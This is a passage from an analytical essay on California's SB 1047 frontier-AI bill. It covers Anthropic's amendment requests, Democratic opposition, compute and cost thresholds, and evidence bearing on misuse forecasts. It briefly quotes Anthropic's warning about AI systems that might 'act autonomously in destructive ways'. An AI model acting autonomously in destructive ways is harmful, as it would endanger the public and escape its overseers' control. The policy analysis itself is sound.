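| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Mentions neither remedy | Partly adopted |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations, and drop the catch-all category of critical harm | Catch-all kept; developers' duties give way only where they strictly conflict with a federal contract | Mostly refused |

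By this count, the Legislature adopted five of the fifteen requests, partly adopted six, and refused or mostly refused four. That is close to Amodei's description of the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

In *AI #78*, Mowshowitz judged the response to the same requests more favorably. He counted eight as fully or almost fully granted, five as partly granted and two as refused, and called this "a very good result". He considered the end of the Frontier Model Division a complete success for Anthropic, although another agency inherited several of its powers. He also thought the whistleblower rules had mostly changed as Anthropic wanted, while Amodei complained that the Legislature had not addressed the problem. The final text supports Amodei on that point. Some of the other differences may be due to timing, since the Legislature amended the bill again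 on 22 August.

A simple count also gives a minor drafting point the same weight as Anthropic's central request, which was to limit enforcement before harm occurred. On fines, the final bill was arguably more lenient to developers than Anthropic had asked. The company had wanted the state to be able to act against a developer that lied about its protocol. The final text banned misleading statements about a protocol only where they broke another state law, and the state could usually fine a developer only after harm had occurred or when it was imminent. A developer that published a false account of its testing might have faced an injunction, or a penalty under another law, but probably no fine under SB 1047 itself.

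Some of the refusals mattered more than others. Anthropic thought a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the staff dealing with them. Mowshowitz explained that the bill kept the deadline because it matched an existing rule for cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also said the bill's customer identification rules duplicated "existing federal requirements", but this was an overstatement because the Commerce Department had proposed such rules in January 2024 and had not finalized them.

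The disagreement about whistleblowers was more serious. Anthropic feared that staff would leak trade secrets over complaints that had little to do with catastrophe. It proposed keeping California's existing protections, but those did little for employees like Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had worried about conduct that was dangerous but legal. Under Anthropic's version, an employee who thought a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have had no new protection if their employer had followed its own protocol.

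News coverage gave Anthropic much of the credit for the August amendments. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quoted Wiener as saying he believed he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Anthropic was not the only critic asking for these changes. SafeSecureAI's overview of the amendments attributes the removal of uniform pricing to feedback from start-ups and larger companies, and the removal of the Frontier Model Division to people worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The table therefore shows how far the bill moved towards Anthropic's position, but not how much of that change was due to Anthropic.

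### The objections that remained in August

Amodei still worried that the state could make its advice binding in practice. The Government Operations Agency would publish guidance on preventing critical harm, which developers had to consider but did not have to follow. It would also write binding regulations for auditors. Developers could ignore their auditor's recommendations, but the auditor had to check whether they had met all their safety duties, including reasonable care. An auditor might decide that reasonable care required following the agency's guidance, and report a company that had not followed it.

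The Attorney General would have had access to that report and could have asked a court for an injunction even if nobody had been hurt. Amodei listed injunctions as a separate concern, calling them "a vector for overreach". Together with the audits, injunctions could have restored some of the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic had tried to remove. Amodei's "best understanding" was that the audit rules would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but he found the wording ambiguous enough to worry about.

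The bill's sponsors defended its use of injunctions. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote in SafeSecureAI's overview that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A company that disagreed with the agency about the best way to run a test would probably have faced little risk of one, but a company that had run no tests at all might have received a court order. The bill's supporters wanted such orders, which Anthropic's July proposal would often have prevented.

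Amodei thought the remaining burdens were "likely to be manageable" if state officials used their powers carefully. He told Newsom that companies like Anthropic could probably comply with the bill, and that it largely exempted smaller ones. His assessment was useful to Wiener because Anthropic expected to have to comply. Other large developers had warned that the bill would slow innovation or drive AI work out of California.

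Kwon sent OpenAI's letter to Wiener on the same day that Amodei sent his letter to Newsom. Both men thought the federal government should, at least in theory, handle dangers to national security. Kwon concluded that California should leave the matter alone. Amodei expected Congress to act too late, since he thought serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away. He suggested that California could draw on federal expertise by using guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. The bill already required the state's own guidance to be consistent with the institute's.

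The two Anthropic letters also described the danger differently. In July the company warned of misuse and of AI systems that might "act autonomously in destructive ways". In August Amodei wrote to Newsom about misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and biology, but did not mention AI acting on its own. He may simply have chosen the risks a governor would find easiest to believe.

### Whose fault was the opposition?

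Amodei thought the speed of AI progress made regulation urgent but also meant that researchers were still working out which precautions worked. He wanted adaptable rules for now and thought more prescriptive ones might make sense in as little as two or three years. He also warned that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the idea of regulating catastrophic risk. He thought SB 1047 had met so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated this issue until very late in the process".

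There is some evidence for this. Wiener removed the perjury clause, the pricing rule and the Frontier Model Division only in mid-August, about two weeks before the final votes, after critics had attacked them all summer. The pricing rule had little to do with catastrophe. The LessWrong contributor guessed that it was included to please Economic Security California Action, the sponsor most interested in the distribution of economic power.

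Mowshowitz collected reactions to the amended bill, which showed that some critics had softened. The economist Samuel Hammond, who had earlier said the bill went too far, called it "a very reasonable bill". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said the successive changes had resolved his two main concerns, though he did not fully support the bill. Dean Ball accepted that the bill had improved but still opposed it, and the journalist Kelsey Piper thought the latest changes had made it worse at its main task of overseeing extremely powerful systems.

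In July Anthropic had predicted that removing unnecessary provisions "could broaden support", but OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed after the amendments. The Legislature had accepted only some of the changes Anthropic had requested, so this was not a complete test of the prediction. Still, their continued opposition suggests that careless drafting was not those companies' main objection.

### The dispute over motives

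Many people in the safety movement had expected more from Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and presented itself as the leading developer most concerned with safety. In an article published as the August amendments emerged, Lovely quoted a researcher at a leading AI company who said colleagues in safety were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Vox that preventing enforcement until after a catastrophe was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials".

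Tegmark also accused the company of "a cynical procedural move", saying its amendments touched on the work of every committee in the Legislature and so might give each another chance to kill the bill. But the bill went from the Appropriations Committee to the Assembly floor. Most of the changes in the July letter also deleted or limited existing provisions, as one would expect from a company that wanted a narrower law. The letter therefore does not show that Anthropic was trying to kill the bill, though the company may have had a different aim in private.

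Anthropic's business ties gave critics another reason for suspicion. Lovely reported that the company had taken $6 billion in investment from Google and Amazon and belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047. Google and Amazon rent out large computing clusters, so the bill would have made them carry out the customer checks that Anthropic wanted removed. That gave Anthropic a possible motive for the request, but there is no direct evidence that the investors were behind it. Anthropic said the checks, like several other provisions it wanted changed, had little to do with how developers made their models safe.

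Anthropic's letters are the clearest evidence that it withheld its endorsement. The July letter's subject line ended with "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", the usual way to tell legislators an organisation's position. The August letter's subject line contained only the bill's number and author. Jack Clark, a co-founder who led Anthropic's policy work, said publicly that the second letter "isn't an endorsement", but some of the bill's supporters treated it as one. Alexander wrote in his history of the campaign that Anthropic had "dithered" but "ultimately came out in support".

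Anthropic did not break a promise by stopping short of endorsing SB 1047. In July it had promised to support the bill only if the Legislature made all the changes it requested, and had warned that it "may or may not" do so if legislators accepted only some. But Amodei's judgement that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs would have justified a cautious endorsement like the one Musk gave five days later. Mowshowitz had urged Anthropic to support the bill publicly and had written that he would trust the company less if it stayed neutral.

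Other people thought Anthropic had made the bill workable. Wiener had reason to resent the company for weakening his bill, but he later praised the company warmly. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), he said it could be hard to tell where AI companies would come down on safety, but "Never Anthropic." He had good reason to be generous, since Anthropic had endorsed his next bill, SB 53, that day. In August 2024 he had been more guarded, telling Lovely that his team liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, but he was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement.

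It is also unclear whether the bill needed the amendments to pass. Before the July letter, it had met almost no recorded opposition. The final Assembly vote was much closer, so the amendments may have won votes the bill would otherwise have lost. They did not persuade Newsom, and none of Anthropic's fifteen requests would have addressed his main complaint, that the bill ignored where people used a model.

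Amodei told KQED in 2025 that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. It saw "a good idea at the heart of it" but feared that precise tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. That fear fits the July version better than the final one, which let developers choose their own tests and did not require them to specify each one before training. But the concern about rigid rules appears in both 2024 letters, so Amodei did not invent it afterwards to explain why the company had held back.

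Anthropic's self-interest is harder to assess, because the company could have benefited from either a strict law or a loose one. It already had a safety plan, which it had found "a reasonable burden" for any developer able to train a covered model, so a strict law might have helped it by burdening less prepared competitors more. Its request for a looser law is evidence against the theory that it wanted to use the bill to hold back rivals, but is consistent with both a sincere belief in flexible rules and a company's ordinary wish to avoid being sued. The August letter also drew a warning from Garry Tan of Y Combinator that Anthropic's customers would "notice how decelerationist you are".

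## The congressional Democrats who opposed a Democratic bill

Eight Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 six days before Amodei told him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill the day after the House members' request. Wiener and most of the legislators who voted for the bill were also Democrats.

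### The statements of August 2024

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener first, in a letter dated 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She was confident of his good intentions and supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. But she thought much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis" and urged the Legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

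Ro Khanna, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on 13 August, which the local blog Opportunity Now reproduced in *Silicon Valley Reps*. He agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation, but expected this bill to be ineffective and to punish entrepreneurs and small businesses. He wanted lawmakers to start with labels on AI-generated products, then pass stronger privacy and antitrust laws.

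Lofgren and Khanna signed the letter to Newsom on 15 August, along with Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that SB 1047 would create unnecessary risks for the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit," according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Pelosi cited their letter and Fei-Fei Li's Fortune article in a statement on 16 August. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported.

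On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again, this time to Robert Rivas, Speaker of the State Assembly. Their letter is the most useful of the five documents because it responds to the amended bill and explains why they still opposed it.

### Testing and present harms

Lofgren mainly objected that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Like Meta, she complained that developers had no standard tests to follow. She added that the bill relied on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written.

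Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that NIST had published a detailed draft in July. He thought waiting for completely clear standards would mean never passing a law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice correctly added in *Setting the Record Straight* that developers did not have to follow NIST's guidance.

Lofgren also wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Her complaint about testing weakens this point, because if nobody can reliably test whether a model is dangerous, a lack of evidence that it is dangerous is not very reassuring. Her underlying disagreement with Wiener was that she wanted better evidence before the state imposed duties, and he wanted developers to take precautions while researchers gathered it.

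She thought the Legislature should first deal with existing harms, such as misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Wiener replied that Congress often combines many proposals in one large bill, whereas California's Legislature considers them separately. He named nine other pending AI bills, on subjects such as election deepfakes, discrimination by automated decision tools and the labelling of synthetic content. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills.

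With his list, he answered the charge that California was ignoring present harms, but the list did little for workers who might lose their jobs. By contrast, Khanna's three proposals (labels, privacy rules and antitrust law) would not have required anyone to test whether a model could help attack a power grid.

### Open models and the case for Washington

Lofgren shared Li's fear that developers would stop publishing their models if they were held responsible for other people's misuse. She cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which had advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. She also warned that companies might withhold products from California, as Meta had recently done with an advanced model in Europe. Wiener replied that companies had threatened to leave over the state's privacy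 law but had stayed. This only partly answered her warning, because a company can stay in California and still withhold a model there.

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that SB 1047 would do little to stop people from making biological or chemical weapons, because if California discouraged the release of a dangerous open model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could download it. They proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all had their headquarters in California. Controls on physical tools would also do nothing about cyberattacks, another of the bill's critical harms.

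The two congresswomen had defended California's privacy laws and clean-air rules against pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. They thought AI was different because the United States needed to protect its lead over China and only the federal government could negotiate international rules.

Wiener answered that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data." Gandhi, like Saunders and Kokotajlo, pointed out that Congress could still override California. Lofgren remained optimistic, saying in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance." Her committee had recently advanced nine bills, but KQED reported that no committee had passed anything on the scale of SB 1047.

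After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members of Congress who had sought it to pass federal versions of the SB 1047 provisions they had praised, including whistleblower protection (MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House task force on AI, wanted Congress to lead on AI regulation, as Lofgren and Eshoo did. In Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of 'patchwork' state AI laws* (2025), he said the country would otherwise repeat its experience with data privacy, where states had filled the gap with competing laws. He was speaking about state AI laws in general, several months after the veto. In June 2026, nearly two years after Lofgren had asked California to wait, Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, had a bill that was still in draft, according to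 Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). It addressed catastrophic risks and would bar states from regulating model development for three years.

### What the amendments had already changed

The eight Democrats sent their letter on the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with Wiener's largest set of amendments, so they were criticising a version that the amendments were about to replace. The table compares their main complaints with the amended bill.

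| Complaint | Raised by | Position in the amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot certify how a model will behave in other people's hands | Joint letter | Largely met: reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance, and the certification under penalty of perjury went |
| The bill punishes small businesses | Khanna | Met for those that fine-tune models for less than $10 million; they could still lose access to open models |
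| A "kill switch" would scare off anyone building on a model | Lofgren | Already wrong about downloaded copies; the new text made this clearer |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Lofgren, joint letter | Narrowed, but not removed |
| The bill neglects present harms | Lofgren, joint letter | Not met |
| Congress should regulate this subject | Lofgren and Eshoo | Not met |

Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the amendments. They asked the science committee's Democratic staff for a memo on them and praised a new public reporting requirement as a gain for transparency. But they shared the fear of regulatory capture by the few large companies that the bill covered. They wanted small firms to have a way to meet the same requirements as large ones, which is hard to reconcile with Khanna's concern about burdening small firms.

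Gandhi asked Pelosi and the eight signatories to withdraw their opposition if the bill passed the Assembly. Pelosi repeated her opposition on the radio the day after the vote, and Lofgren welcomed the veto.

### A split inside one party

Most Democrats in the Legislature voted for SB 1047, but most of the best-known Democrats outside the Legislature who took a side opposed it. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, wrote to oppose the bill on 26 August. She agreed with its overall intent but wanted more time to find a solution "that doesn't add unnecessary bureaucracy." By then the bill no longer included a proposed new regulator. Her office could not be reached to explain which bureaucracy she meant, according to Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*. Wiener replied that he fully supported Breed as mayor but respectfully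 disagreed with her about the bill.

Only nine of California's 40 House Democrats joined these statements against the bill: Pelosi and the eight who signed the letter. The disagreement was therefore not simply between state and federal Democrats. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who co-chaired the AI task force with Obernolte, did not sign the letter.

Geography doesn't explain how Democrats split over SB 1047. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented parts of Silicon Valley, but Peters came from San Diego, Bera from the Sacramento area, and the other three opponents from in and around Los Angeles. Wiener, the bill's author, represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Rivas, whose district overlapped with Lofgren's, voted for the bill after she asked him to stop it.

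### Advisers, donors and a House seat

The simplest explanation is that these Democrats believed what they wrote. Lofgren and Eshoo had worked on federal AI legislation for years and said they had consulted the scientists and engineers on the committee's staff. Their letter cited research on open models and congressional testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of talk of AI causing human extinction. Some of the scepticism about catastrophe therefore came from academics who were critical of the industry.

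They did not always read this research carefully. They wrote that a statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent abilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. According to that analysis, sudden jumps in ability can be an effect of how researchers score the tests. A model that improves gradually can still become dangerous.

The members' arguments also resembled the industry's. Lofgren repeated Li's mistake about the kill switch one day after Li's article appeared. In a Guardian opinion article, Garrison Lovely reported that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the joint letter. That suggests the firm was in contact with someone who had the letter, but it does not show that the firm wrote the letter or persuaded anyone who did not already agree.

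In The American Prospect, Lovely added up what Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had received over their careers from their 20 largest sources. About $2.7 million had come from leading AI companies and investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies in industry groups that opposed the bill. Together, these contributions made up nearly half the total. Google was the largest donor, with almost $1 million.

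These totals include gifts from the companies' employees, many of whom probably lived in the three districts, so the influence of donors is hard to separate from that of constituents. They also cover whole careers, and Lofgren and Eshoo had each been in Congress for about 30 years. Eshoo was retiring and had no further campaign to pay for. Lofgren's sympathy for technology companies also long predated SB 1047. The American Prospect (2021) traced it back to at least 2009, when she praised a legal settlement over Google Books. A politician who has spent decades among an industry's workers and donors will probably find its arguments persuasive, but nobody has shown that a particular donation led anyone to sign.

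Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. When reporters raised the job in 2021, during a fight over antitrust bills, Lofgren said it did not affect her positions, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Democrat Opponent Of Anti-Big Tech Bills*. Any effect on her view of SB 1047 is conjecture, and her daughter's job could not explain why seven other members signed.

Pelosi's household also had a financial interest in the industry. Her disclosure for 2023 listed between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. There is no evidence that this influenced her either, and one state's safety rules probably would not have changed the value of those companies much.

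The most common theory about why Pelosi opposed the bill concerned her seat in Congress, which Wiener was expected to run for when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reported that her intervention was "widely seen as an effort to undercut Wiener." Pelosi denied this motive in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, saying her position "has nothing to do with elections."

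Wiener's ambition and the talk of Christine Pelosi's candidacy were real, but the idea that they motivated Nancy Pelosi's opposition to the bill is a guess. Christine Pelosi announced in November 2025 that she would run for Wiener's State Senate seat instead of Congress (SFist, *Christine Pelosi Will Not Run for Congress, Will Run for State Senate*, 2025), but her mother may have expected something different in August 2024. The theory also doesn't explain the opposition of Lofgren, who came out against the bill nine days before Nancy Pelosi did.

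### How unusual it was, and how much it mattered

Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely contacted the Legislature about state bills, and the eight signatories called their letter "somewhat unusual", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Pelosi's statement was apparently her first against a fellow Democrat's state bill in her decades in Congress, according to Lovely.

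Nancy Pelosi had, however, backed state legislation before. In *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (Office of Nancy Pelosi, 2018), she praised Wiener's "great leadership" on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. That bill regulated telephone and cable companies rather than the Bay Area's large technology firms, but her support shows that she had no settled objection to Wiener's bills or to California acting before Congress did.

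Business groups quickly cited the Democrats' statements, which let them tell a Democratic governor that senior members of his own party agreed with them. CalChamber (2024) publicised Lofgren's letter within two days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cited both Lofgren and Khanna, and NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition letter, quoted the eight Democrats.

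The Legislature passed the bill despite the congressional Democrats' opposition. Politico reported that Lofgren had personally urged state lawmakers to reject it before a key vote. Some observers thought she and Pelosi had more influence on Newsom. Roll Call wrote that he had vetoed the bill at the urging of critics who included members of Congress, and Lovely wrote in The Guardian that Pelosi's statement "probably" doomed it.

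Pelosi was close to Newsom, so her opposition plausibly influenced his veto, but Politico called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year". He had long-standing ties to the technology industry, whose wealthy employees and investors pay much of California's income tax, and he had already rejected other bills that would have restricted the industry. Pelosi and the eight signatories made it easier for him to veto a Democratic bill, but he might well have done so without them.

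## Two factual disputes: model size and how near catastrophe was

Two of the disagreements over SB 1047 were about facts, so events since 2024 can help us judge them. The bill's supporters thought the computing power used to train a model was a workable guide to how dangerous it might be, but Newsom disagreed. Supporters also thought AI might make catastrophic misuse possible within a few years, while many opponents considered such harm speculative.

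### Why the bill counted operations

A threshold based on computing power was attractive partly because it largely spared small firms, as Anthropic had told Newsom. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, a figure no regulator could change.

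A developer can also estimate the size of a training run before it starts, because it has to budget for the chips. SB 1047 depended on such estimates, since some of its duties applied before training began. A law covering only models that had failed a danger test could not have imposed those duties in time, because there would have been no model to test.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) discussed this problem in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned in September 2024, the month of the veto. They compared thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of training, the model's performance on tests, and its effect on the public (such as its number of users). Test results become available only after training, and effects on the public only after release. Outsiders can also sometimes check training compute, because companies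 that run data centres can see how much a customer uses. SB 1047's record-keeping rules for cloud companies would have given California this kind of check on developers who rented their chips.

These conveniences matter only if compute is related to danger. Developers had found that, with the same methods, more training compute generally produced a more capable model. A model that is better at programming or biology is also likely to be more useful to someone planning an attack. But the operation count doesn't measure the model's safeguards or who has access to it, and the relationship between compute and capability changes whenever methods improve.

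### Newsom's objection

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered. He thought regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

The best support for this comes from biology. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences can be far smaller than a general-purpose chatbot and still be useful for designing biological agents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, on which Wiener had drawn heavily, accounted for this by setting a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and another of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower threshold. Newsom had therefore found a real gap, but the Legislature could have filled it with a similar threshold.

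Newsom's point about small models implied that the bill covered too little, whereas most of its critics had complained that it covered too much. He also objected that the bill burdened large models even when people used them for harmless things. The two objections are compatible, because a poor measure of danger can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But a law that avoided both errors would have to measure danger directly, and someone would first have to decide which models to test.

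Bommasani and colleagues recommended that lawmakers not use training compute alone. They thought it might work best as "an initial filter", an easy way to find the developers who deserve closer attention. Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's most prominent critics, was among the three people who led the report.

They explained why compute is a poor final test. Models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of it, and better algorithms can quickly make a fixed threshold obsolete. Developers were also using more compute to have models answer questions, so training made up a smaller share of the total. Developers can also train one model on the output of another, a technique called distillation, so a small training run can produce some of the abilities of a much larger one.

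SB 1047 was closer to the report's advice than Newsom's message suggests. The bill used compute and cost as an initial filter to decide which developers had to test their models, and the tests then helped decide whether developers could release them. The weakness was that the state had no way to add a dangerous model that the filter had missed.

European law can cover models below its default threshold of 10^25 operations. Regulators can consider test results, the number of business users and other evidence, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the threshold. The March version of SB 1047 had a simpler rule that covered any smaller model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Legislature dropped that provision, which made it easier for small developers to know whether the bill applied to them but left the bill more exposed to Newsom's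 objection.

### What 10^26 operations cost

The $100 million condition created another problem, which would have grown as computing became cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, the leading training chip of 2024, achieved in practice. The time needed for 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

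A company with 29,000 of these chips could finish in 100 days. At a market price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million, and the bill would cover any model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations. At $1.40, the same run would produce an identical model but cost about $97 million and fall outside the bill. The bill would cover this run only at prices above $1.44 per chip-hour.

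| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest training run above both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $278 million | 1.00 × 10^26 operations |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

A small drop in price below $1.44 an hour would have made little difference, because a developer could have avoided coverage only by keeping its run close to the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. At 50 cents an hour, however, it could have used nearly three times that many operations without being covered.

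Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. If a chip did twice as much work for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would again cost $69 million. Developers can also train with less precise arithmetic, which lets the same chip perform more operations per second. The bill counted all "integer or floating-point operations" equally, so a company could have roughly halved its cost per operation by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

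The Government Operations Agency's power to revise the threshold starting in 2027 would have done little to solve this, because the agency could change the operation count but not the $100 million. The original count would also have stayed in force if the agency had not adopted a new one in time, according to the bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

As a result, the agency could have made the bill much narrower but hardly any broader. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Lowering the compute threshold to the European level of 10^25 would therefore have added only models trained with between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and at $1.40 per chip-hour it would have added none. A run of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million at the higher price, so the Legislature would have had to lower the dollar threshold to cover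 such a run.

The agency would have had more freedom over the fine-tuning threshold, because the minimum cost there was only $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million, so the agency could have lowered it by about three-quarters before reaching that minimum.

The fixed $100 million threshold was a sincere promise to small companies, and it would have protected them. But it would also have protected a rich company that had learned to train powerful models cheaply.

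### The Claude models of 2026

This had happened by December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. He attributed recent gains mainly to better algorithms. In June 2024, the Assembly committee had estimated that the best existing models, which were far less capable, used about a tenth of the threshold.

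How Kaplan's figure applies to SB 1047 depends on which training he counted. Developers first pretrain a model to predict large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on practice tasks. Much of Kaplan's essay concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and leaves out reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a note on the forum LessWrong, reported a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the operation count also includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

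This matches the counting rule in SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, SB 53 adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. SB 1047 had no such instruction and set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, so a court might have left reinforcement learning out of the main count. That would have made the bill's count smaller than Anthropic's, so a model below 10^26 operations by Anthropic's method would also have been below it under SB 1047. Distillation might have been an exception if a court had also counted the computing behind the older model's output, but nothing in the bill's definition called for that.

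SB 1047 might still have covered some of Anthropic's models. A reply to backslashN's note pointed out that the company's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the largest may have used more than 10^26 operations. If they also cost more than $100 million, Anthropic would have had to write protocols for them and hire auditors. It would not have had to do this for its cheaper models, even though some of those had also advanced the frontier.

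McCandlish thought regulators should respond. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said Anthropic had described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 since June 2026. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believed it trained models more efficiently. Outsiders cannot easily check that belief, since developers usually keep their training figures secret.

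That secrecy weakens one argument for compute thresholds. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing Anthropic used, so they could not tell which of its models were above the threshold. A state regulator with access to cloud companies' records would have known more, but it would still have depended on developers to say how much of their computing went into each model.

Newsom was right that a size threshold would miss dangerous models, but he had warned about small, specialised ones, and most of the evidence from 2026 concerns a different kind. The Claude models were general-purpose systems from one of the world's richest AI companies, and they escaped the threshold because the company had become better at training. Supporters can still note that Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The companies with the most compute were still building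 the most capable models in 2026, even if each model needed less of it. A rule based on a company's total spending might have identified those companies more reliably, although Bommasani and colleagues warned that small developers such as China's DeepSeek can also produce influential models.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, so by signing it Newsom accepted a measure he had criticised a year earlier. The bill dropped the requirement that a model cost $100 million to train. It also left the threshold harder to change, because lawmakers replaced a power to adjust the law's scope by regulation with yearly recommendations to the Legislature, according to a 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

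### What people predicted about misuse

Anthropic made its forecast about misuse twice in its August 2024 letter. It first wrote that its work with experts on biological and cyber threats showed "a trend towards the potential for serious misuses", perhaps in as little as one to three years. Later it predicted that AI would develop powerful abilities in those fields that people "could" misuse, on the same timescale. Both statements were about what AI would make possible, and neither predicted a catastrophe by a particular date.

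The forecast of one to three years from August 2024 runs until August 2027, so the period had not ended by December 2026. The words "as little as" also make the forecast hard to disprove, since Anthropic could say it had only described how soon the danger might arrive. But the forecast would look poor if models had shown no sign of dangerous abilities by late 2026.

The doubters made different claims. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz had dismissed most of the danger as science fiction, while Zoe Lofgren had pointed to the lack of scientific evidence that models caused mass casualties. Newsom rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve", but he wanted the law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

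Bommasani and colleagues later argued that the evidence lawmakers consider should include simulations, historical cases and adversarial tests, in which people try to make a system fail, as well as harms that have already occurred. By that standard, a model's performance in a test can be good evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened. Lofgren's standard was stricter, and few forecasts of rare disasters could have met it.

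### Software flaws and escaped models

The evidence for Anthropic's forecast is strongest in cybersecurity. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck credited AI with most of the increase over 2025. Defenders need to find these flaws to fix them, but attackers can use the same ability to break into systems.

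The number of flaws discovered more than doubled, while the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent. The number of exploited flaws therefore also more than doubled, though a typical flaw was no more likely to be exploited. The figures support the prediction that AI would become powerful at finding weaknesses, but they do not show how many attackers used AI or whether any attack came close to a critical harm.

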